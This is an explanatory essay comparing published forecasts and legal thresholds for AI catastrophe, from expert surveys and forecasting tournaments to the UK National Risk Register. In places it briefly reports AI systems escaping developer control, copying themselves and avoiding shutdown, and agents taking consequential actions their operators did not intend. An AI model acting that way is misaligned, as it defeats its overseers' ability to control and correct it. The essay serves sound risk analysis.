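The institute describes the estimated risk as roughly five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the estimates for 2030 differ more than twelvefold, from 0.08% under slow progress to 1% under rapid progress. The forecasters explained that faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. Someone could quote either 2030 figure to make the risk look negligible or alarming, and would still be reporting the survey accurately if they named the scenario.

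Fifty deaths would be enough to count under the first question, while the second requires about 800 million. The estimates for 2050 fall from 62% on the first question to 2% on the second, as one would expect from people who think AI will probably cause a serious accident but is unlikely to destroy much of civilisation.

LEAP also asks about money separately, which makes those answers easier to use. The median expert expected the losses that victims report to the FBI to keep rising:

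| Forecast of yearly cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

With rapid progress, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. The median for that year is $24 billion higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. This extra loss is only part of AI's added risk, because criminals also have AI in the slow scenario.

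The experts also answered a separate question about political harm. If progress is rapid, they saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies, a group that includes the United States, Germany and India, would turn authoritarian by 2040. In the Delphi study, an expert worried about this would have had to express that concern on the same scale as deaths and fraud.

The date of a survey matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The Delphi experts answered in autumn 2025, during that period.

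The Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, somewhat higher than the experts' figures without a scenario. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. For smaller disasters, the institute uses combined thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. That is $2.2 million per life, so the death and damage thresholds are much closer in severity than those in the Delphi study or LEAP's harm question.

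### The 2022 tournament

Many of the figures still cited come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in roughly equal numbers. They made forecasts and then refined them in teams over four stages, and they had to explain their reasons in writing. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it, so on the distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting the others' answers.

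Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI-caused extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI-caused extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

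"Catastrophe" had the same meaning as in LEAP. "Extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is slightly broader than the usual meaning. It was still much narrower than "existential catastrophe", which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120. Comparing that with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction exaggerates their disagreement, because Ord's figure could include outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship that people survive.

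The estimates here also rose when the question assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 under this assumption, up from 0.225% in their earlier forecast without it. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%.

The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The forecasts are dated, but they can still be useful for comparison because LEAP used the same threshold. The experts' figures for 2030 are 0.35% in the tournament and 0.3% in LEAP, but the tournament's forecast covered a little over eight years and LEAP's covers about four and a half. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, it is about 0.04% a year in the 2022 forecast and 0.07% a year in the 2026 one. The estimated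 annual risk therefore rose by about half, although the total for the period fell.

The figures for 2100 went the other way, from 12% to 5%. That need not mean that experts have become less worried, because the two studies asked different people. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of its experts, across all subjects, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement. Many of that movement's members have worried about AI for years. (How far anyone should trust such forecasts is a separate question, though Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions.)

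### Catastrophe in Californian and New York law

Legislators use similar words for much smaller events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

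New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that would bring it closer to California's law.

At Righetti's rate, $1 billion corresponds to about 120 lives, so in both laws the threshold for people roughly matches the threshold for money. Neither law attaches a probability to its thresholds, because the laws are meant to establish which dangers a company has to plan for and report. A company that discloses a "catastrophic risk" in California may mean an incident that injures 51 people, while a global catastrophe in LEAP's sense would kill about 16 million times that number.

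### The thresholds side by side

The table gives one or two headline results for each source. Where a source has forecasts for several dates, the table uses the one for 2030.

| Source | Who answered | Harm that counts | Period | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, three rounds (mean) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion or an equivalent harm, from one type of risk | Five years to late 2030 | Business as usual; pragmatic mitigations | 21.5%; 12% (dangerous capabilities) |
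| LEAP, harm event | Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 (median) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2050 | None | 62% |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | Same panel (median) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030 | Slow; rapid progress | 0.08%; 1% |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | About 30 AI experts; 88 superforecasters (medians) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030 | None | 0.35%; 0.01% |
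| 2022 tournament, extinction | Same groups (medians) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2030 | None | 0.02%; 0.0001% |
| AI models' forecasts | Four models, September 2026 (median) | At least 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 | None | 0.47% |
| 2023 researcher survey | Respondents at top AI conferences | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | No date given | AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of them gave at least 10% |
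| California law | Legislature | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | None | None | No probability |
| New York bill, June 2025 | Legislature | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None | None | No probability |

### Making two estimates comparable

The most prominent figure from the Delphi experts is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, and the most prominent from the LEAP experts is 62%, for a harm event. The second figure is almost three times the first, but they measure different things. An assessor can check which group is more worried about AI in five steps.

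1. Write out both events in full. The Delphi figure is the chance that one type of AI risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm by late 2030. The LEAP figure is the chance that AI of any kind causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

2. Bring them to the same period. LEAP's experts also said that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%. (Multiplying two medians is only approximate, and 2031 is slightly later than the Delphi study's end date, but neither changes the picture much.)

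3. Match the scenarios. LEAP's experts made their own assumptions about what governments and companies would do. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% if nobody adds new measures and 12% if they make a modest effort, so the fair comparison is with something between 12% and 21.5%.

4. Compare the thresholds. Any event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion also meets LEAP's threshold, and so do many smaller ones. LEAP's question also covered every type of AI risk, while the Delphi figure is for one of 24. If the two groups held the same views, LEAP's figure should therefore be the higher one, probably by a wide margin.

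5. Check how the researchers summarised the answers. The Delphi figure is a mean and the LEAP figure is a median, so a minority of very worried experts would raise the first more than the second.

After these steps, the estimates are about 15% for the easier threshold and 12–21.5% for the harder one. The Delphi experts now seem more worried than the other group, though the headline figures suggested the opposite.

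Part of the remaining gap may come from harms that only the Delphi study counted, such as the loss of privacy or democracy, and from losses that build up over years without any single event. Another part may come from the study's use of means rather than medians. The rest would be real disagreement or a difference in who agreed to take part. The study's data are online, so an assessor could replace the means with medians and see how much of the gap disappears.

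Some pairs of estimates cannot be matched even this far. The top level of the Delphi study's scale has no upper limit, so its 21.5% covers both $100 billion of fraud and 800 million deaths. To compare it with LEAP's forecasts of a global catastrophe, the assessor would have to know how much of the 21.5% the experts would assign to each, and their answers don't include that. The assessor can say only that the chance of 800 million deaths must be smaller than 21.5%, and should leave the two figures in separate rows.

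## Deciding how much weight the estimates deserve

Two estimates can measure the same thing and both be too unreliable to act on. In July 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on the probabilities of human extinction cited in debates over AI policy. They did not object to forecasting as research.

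Narayanan and Kapoor judge a forecast by whether the forecaster can justify the number to someone who doubts it. A government that restricts the release of downloadable AI models owes a reason to the people it prevents from using them. "Experts put the risk at 3%" is a reason only if the experts can explain how they arrived at 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify such an estimate, and they think all three fail for extinction.

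### Frequencies, models and hunches

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change it by only 20% or so. Extinction by AI has no such comparison group. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

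A causal model can sometimes help estimate the risk of an event that has few or no precedents. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no existing theory of either yields a trustworthy number.

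The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to show on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the written reasons that forecasters had to give, and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence.

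Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities, so it does little to support such an estimate when the forecaster can't explain it. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two give different answers to only one question in a hundred. They calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

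Those enormous figures come from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, by the same arithmetic as for 300 clean test runs. Researchers can therefore find out who overstates small probabilities in general, but they can't show that skill at forecasting one sort of rare event carries over to AI, so that part of the objection stands.

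### Does every decision imply a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, and their complaint about missing models applies less to narrower harms. Righetti's model of bioterrorism and Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks are both causal. These models still rely on judgement where data are missing. Righetti, for example, borrowed a rate from assassination attempts. People qualified to make such judgements are also scarce. Participants at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues said that few experts understand both a particular danger and how companies develop AI, and some doubted that general forecasters could make up for this on technical questions.

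The usual reply to the two authors is that people who decline to state a probability still assume one. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made this case in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that speakers at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is above zero and big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is.

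Some arithmetic shows what a decision implies. If the only reason for a measure is to prevent a catastrophe, it is worth its cost when:

Probability of catastrophe > cost ÷ (harm × share of the risk removed)

As an invented example, suppose a measure costs £20 billion and removes 2% of the risk of a catastrophe that would do £100 trillion of harm. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above 20 billion ÷ (100 trillion × 0.02), or 1%. A government that adopts the measure is acting as though the probability is above 1%, and one that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though it is below.

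This is right, but a decision shows only which side of a threshold somebody is on. The government might also have rejected the measure because it doubted the 2% figure or thought the restriction unjust on such thin evidence. And having to act on some probability doesn't make a survey's 3% a good estimate.

The reply works better against critics who reject the numbers and then draw confident conclusions of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty should count against both sides. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) similarly objects that a *Nature* editorial dismissed some scientists' fears about AI as fearmongering without showing that the editors had the high level of certainty needed to dismiss so grave a danger.

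Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why forecasts might be too high, because in their view the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for making laws, but using it to measure a risk biases the estimate, since the assessor corrects errors in only one direction.

They also doubt that numbers help people communicate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%, which startled people who study the subject. But without the number, her listeners would have kept thinking she considered the risk tiny. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities, cites a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting as evidence that numerical estimates add useful information. Those forecasts were about events that people could soon check,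 so the experiment supports using numbers in general more than it supports any specific estimate of the chance of extinction.

### What 38 answers showed

Three months before the tournament began, its organisers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. But the tournament included some short-range questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

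Four of them concerned AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
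| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four errors are not independent, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of progress in language models would probably have made all of them.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps specialists simply expect faster progress in the technology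 they work on.

The groups' accuracy barely differed over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters were much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's answer, but still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

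The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust. It found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. This was a weak test, because people who disagreed about extinction had mostly given similar short-range forecasts. Karger had expected that similarity, since the start of an exponential curve looks like a flat line.

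The superforecasters' record therefore can't settle the argument over extinction. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, preferred their estimates to the experts', partly because of evidence on track records that he called scant. The newer results do little to strengthen that evidence. He also noted that people who thought catastrophe less likely were better at predicting what other participants would say, but that skill may have little to do with predicting future events.

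The experts' better showing on AI doesn't prove them right about extinction either. Even if the superforecasters' misses convinced them that artificial general intelligence was certain to arrive by 2070, their answers after the tournament imply that they would put the chance of extinction at 1%, while the experts gave 6% on the same assumption. Most of that disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists, which can't be settled by the benchmark results so far. An assessor can reasonably use the results to raise the same forecasters' estimates of near-term AI progress, and to prefer a group's median to a single expert's guess.

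Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, noticed that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. That could explain the pattern, but so could a sincere belief that the danger begins only with much more capable AI.

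### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides disagreed just because they hadn't listened to each other. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and talking, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

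The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments in the project were not what changed their estimates.

They also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. For their forecasts to be consistent, the 0.1% has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

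0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × 0.091%)

If the finding never emerges, their estimate should therefore fall to about 0.09%, which would barely change their view. In expectation, resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The groups agreed more than one would expect from the headline figures. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, population collapse and widespread misery. They disagreed largely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

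They also started from different assumptions about what happens by default. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought that more intelligent species tend to wipe out less intelligent ones. A reader of the report noticed that the concerned group's own list of reasons began with the point that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. The point can greatly change the estimate. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The probability of extinction is then about 11% if extinction needs all ten steps, but about 89% if survival needs them.

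The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so 0.12% and 20% don't represent the range of expert opinion. The result does suggest that people waiting for an agreed number won't get one from more discussion alone.

### Who agrees to take part

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, and probably more likely to spend months forecasting them. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned experts came through referrals from the project's funder and the effective altruism movement.

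A survey's average can overstate experts' concern if worried experts are more likely to reply. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 experts would put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the rest at 0.5%, so the average across all of them is 1.45%. If half of the worried experts reply but only a tenth of the others do, the average among those who reply is 3.9%. The median stays at 0.5%, but it would jump to 10% if worried experts became a majority of those replying.

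Selection can also push estimates down. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, where expecting little change often works, as the success of the simple rules suggests. Selecting forecasters this way may therefore favour people who are slow to expect upheaval.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer again in odds. The median fell to one in 30 million.

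With eight billion people alive, a 2% probability implies 160 million expected deaths, and one in 30 million implies fewer than 300. The second figure isn't necessarily better. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked the closest number available.

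As of the interview in September 2024, nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters. People who use probabilities every day are probably harder to sway, but the wording changed the public's answer by a factor of 600,000, and an effect a thousandth as large would still change an answer by a factor of 600. Careful researchers would ask for the same probability with both wordings and publish both answers.

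### Means, medians and pooling

Researchers then have to combine many answers into one, and their choice of method can change the result a lot. The AI experts' forecasts for extinction had quartiles of 0.25%, 3% and 12%, so the median was 3%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, the next quarter at least 3% and the next at least 0.25%, so the mean must be at least (12 + 3 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 4, or 3.8%. It could be far higher, depending on the highest answers.

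The choice of method for combining estimates matters most when opinion splits into camps. The plain average of the collaboration's 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%. An assessor who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should use the 10% to calculate expected loss. Lohn (2026) says in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that pooling is more suitable when people have weighed the same evidence differently. A median protects against a few careless or wild answers. Because each method has its uses, the assessor should show the separate estimates beside any combined figure.

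### Using a number that may be badly wrong

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but the range should show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. He calls the lower figure (1/6) *belief* and the upper figure (4/6) *plausibility*, and the gap between them measures how much is unknown. Somebody who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask also how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

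Those questions are worth asking, but the mathematics behind them needs care. Lohn combines the views of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but one standard rule gives 4.2% if they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen. A danger can also have high plausibility only because nobody has studied it, so high plausibility is a poor guide to how much to spend on it.

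Conditional forecasts are often more useful than a single overall probability, which already includes a guess about how people will respond. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If people were certain to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be near zero, but they would still need to prepare. An assessor should ask for the probability with and without a given safeguard, both of which the biology forecasters estimated.

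Forecasters should state their reasons, partly so that others can see when several estimates come from one source. Karger recalls that some experts in the tournament based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book, and that superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. Ten forecasts that rely on Ord add little to his own estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the tournament's published medians could have the same effect on later surveys, making experts seem to agree when they are copying an earlier answer.

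Finally, the assessor should check whether the decision stays the same across the whole range of estimates. Karger suggests trying both 0.3% and 3%, roughly the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk. When Clancy asked whether faster science is worth the dangers it brings, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. The case for the £20 billion measure also depends on whose estimate is used, because its threshold of 1% falls between the two. The assessor should report this, and look for a cheaper version or for evidence that would narrow the disagreement between the two groups.

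A rule that companies must report AI incidents might cost £500 million and remove 1% of the same risk. It would be worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.05%, so it passes at 3%, at 0.3% and even at the sceptics' 0.12%. But the true probability may lie outside the range of published estimates. If it is one in a million, preventing catastrophe would justify spending only £1 million on the rule, which would also have to prevent £499 million of ordinary harms, such as fraud and faulty software, to be worth its cost.

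## Ranking AI against pandemics, war, climate change and other risks

Ranking AI among other dangers requires estimates for all of them on the same scale. The British government makes such estimates for its National Risk Register, which covers dangers as different as heavy snow and nuclear war. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of an internal security assessment.

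### Ninety-five risks on one grid

The register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and plot it on a grid called a risk matrix. The table gives the 2026 bands, with the death tolls that the 2023 edition used as examples of each impact level.

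| Score | Chance of the scenario happening | Impact | Deaths (2023 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 |

Deaths are only one part of the impact score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 edition, lists seven kinds of impact, including economic damage, disruption to essential services and harm to international relations. Officials combine them into a single score, so a power cut can reach the top level without killing as many people as a pandemic.

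The likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, they consider the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

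Because the periods differ, equally frequent events can fall in different bands. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 1.2% chance of happening in any one year. The accident has about a 5.9% chance over five years, which scores 4, while the attack has about a 2.4% chance over two years, which scores 3. A reader of the matrix would think the accident was more likely.

A pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, as does a failure of the water supply. A nuclear miscalculation between countries that are not British allies gets the same scores as heatwaves and floods, because officials mainly consider the effects inside the UK.

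### Why AI has no square of its own

AI doesn't appear on the matrix as a separate risk. The government divides risks into acute ones, sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, continuous pressures that do damage over years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the growing ability of germs to survive treatment).

The UK government assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 of them. Officials did not assign probabilities to these risks because they thought traditional probabilistic methods work less well for systemic and long-lasting problems. Instead, they collected evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The analysis therefore doesn't rank AI among the 26 either.

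The four-page entry on AI mostly covers gradual harms: biased decisions, lost jobs and tax revenue, fraud, disinformation and the growing power of a few technology companies. It says that easier access to AI, especially through open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers, and that competition between countries could become an arms race. It also links AI to two acute risks on the register, because criminals or states could use it to launch more sophisticated cyber attacks or design biological weapons. It does not discuss loss of control. The government plans a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

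AI also affects the risks that do have a square in the register. The officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks make it worse. According to the guide, AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier for newcomers to launch. The score for a cyber attack should therefore already include some of AI's effect, but the guide doesn't give AI's share separately.

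Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for disinformation or unemployment, which have no obvious starting date. It doesn't suit loss of control, because an AI system that escaped its operators and began damaging other people's computers would be a sudden event requiring an emergency response. On 20 February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next national register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office five days later without saying yes or no, but noted that the science department's separate AI risk register already included loss of control. The next national register, in July, had no entry for it.

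A second question on the same day was about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied on 5 March by describing research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work. Both may reduce the risk, but neither is a plan for what departments would do if control were lost.

The government's position changed after the summer's incidents. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how to identify and report near misses. It warned that a major incident could develop faster and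 spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to. Officials are now preparing for such an incident as an acute risk, although it is not on their matrix of acute risks.

The square for AI is missing because officials assessed AI by a different method from risks such as snow. The results can't be compared, so the omission doesn't show that the government considers AI less serious. A square also wouldn't settle how much AI risk is too much. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

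### Placing an AI catastrophe on the British scale

Although AI has no square, an assessor can still estimate roughly where it would fall. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, one that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, by 2030. If the UK lost a tenth of its roughly 70 million people, about 7 million would die, which gives an impact score of 5. The likelihood depends on how fast AI improves.

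| Assumed AI progress | Chance by 2030 | UK likelihood score | Expected deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1 | 5,600 |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2 | 21,000 |
| Rapid | 1% | On the edge of 3 | 70,000 |

The forecasts cover about four and a half years, close to the register's five. Scaling the 1% to five years gives 1.1%, just inside the band that scores 3.

The assumed pace of progress therefore decides the rank. An assessor who isn't sure about the pace can weight the two scenarios. If p is the probability of rapid progress, and we ignore everything between rapid and slow, then:

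Chance of catastrophe = (p × 1%) + ((1 − p) × 0.08%)

This exceeds 0.2%, the top of the lowest band, once p is above about 13%. So someone who gives rapid progress only a one-in-seven chance should still score the likelihood as 2.

Classing the risk as an accident or an attack also affects its estimated likelihood. The panel's question covered any catastrophe that AI directly causes, which could include a terrorist's AI-designed virus as well as an AI system acting by itself. If officials treated the risk as malicious, they would assess it over two years. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the 0.3% would fall to about 0.13%, which is in the lowest band, and the 1% would fall to about 0.44%. Officials would have to decide whether an AI system that attacks people without instructions is a malicious actor or a malfunctioning machine.

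On the matrix, a pandemic outranks an AI catastrophe in all three rows, because its impact score is the same and its likelihood score is higher. The two risks are closer when compared by expected deaths. In the pandemic scenario, about 35 million people in the UK fall ill. If 1% of them die (an assumption for illustration), that is 350,000 deaths, and a 5–25% chance of the scenario gives 17,500 to 87,500 expected deaths. The AI figure with rapid progress, 70,000, is towards the top of that range, while the figure with slow progress is well below it. If 2.5% of the sick die, the pandemic's range rises to about 44,000 to 219,000. An AI catastrophe then looks comparable with a pandemic only under rapid progress, and probably still ranks second.

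### What a national scale leaves out

The British scale was not designed for global catastrophes, and it fails in the calculation above because its top impact level has no upper limit. That level starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so 1,001 deaths and 7 million deaths get the same score.

Each level's upper limit for deaths is five times the one below it. If the scale continued this way past 5, 350,000 deaths would score 8 and 7 million would score 10. The likelihood bands also rise by a factor of about five, so adding the two scores gives a rough ranking by expected deaths. The pandemic would score 4 + 8, or 12. The AI catastrophe would score 11 with slow progress, 12 with no scenario specified and 12 or 13 with rapid progress. Capping the scale at 5 gives both the same impact score, which hides the difference in deaths and ranks the AI catastrophe below the pandemic.

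The domestic focus also understates the lasting damage from a global catastrophe. A country hit by a flood can usually buy food, borrow equipment and ask its neighbours for help. In a global catastrophe the neighbours would need help too, so 7 million deaths in the UK would do more lasting damage than the same number in a purely national disaster. However, the deaths might be spread unevenly between countries, and the UK could lose much less than a tenth of its population.

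The likelihoods also differ in scope. An official scores one scenario, such as a pandemic with particular features, while the panel estimated the chance of any event, by any route, that passes the 10% threshold. Comparing the two therefore makes the AI risk look slightly more likely than it should.

### The trouble with coarse bands

Even within its intended range, a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one danger has a 4.9% chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 5.1% chance of killing 201. Both score 4 for impact, but the first scores 3 for likelihood and the second scores 4. The second therefore ranks higher, even though its expected loss is about 10 deaths and the first's is 49.

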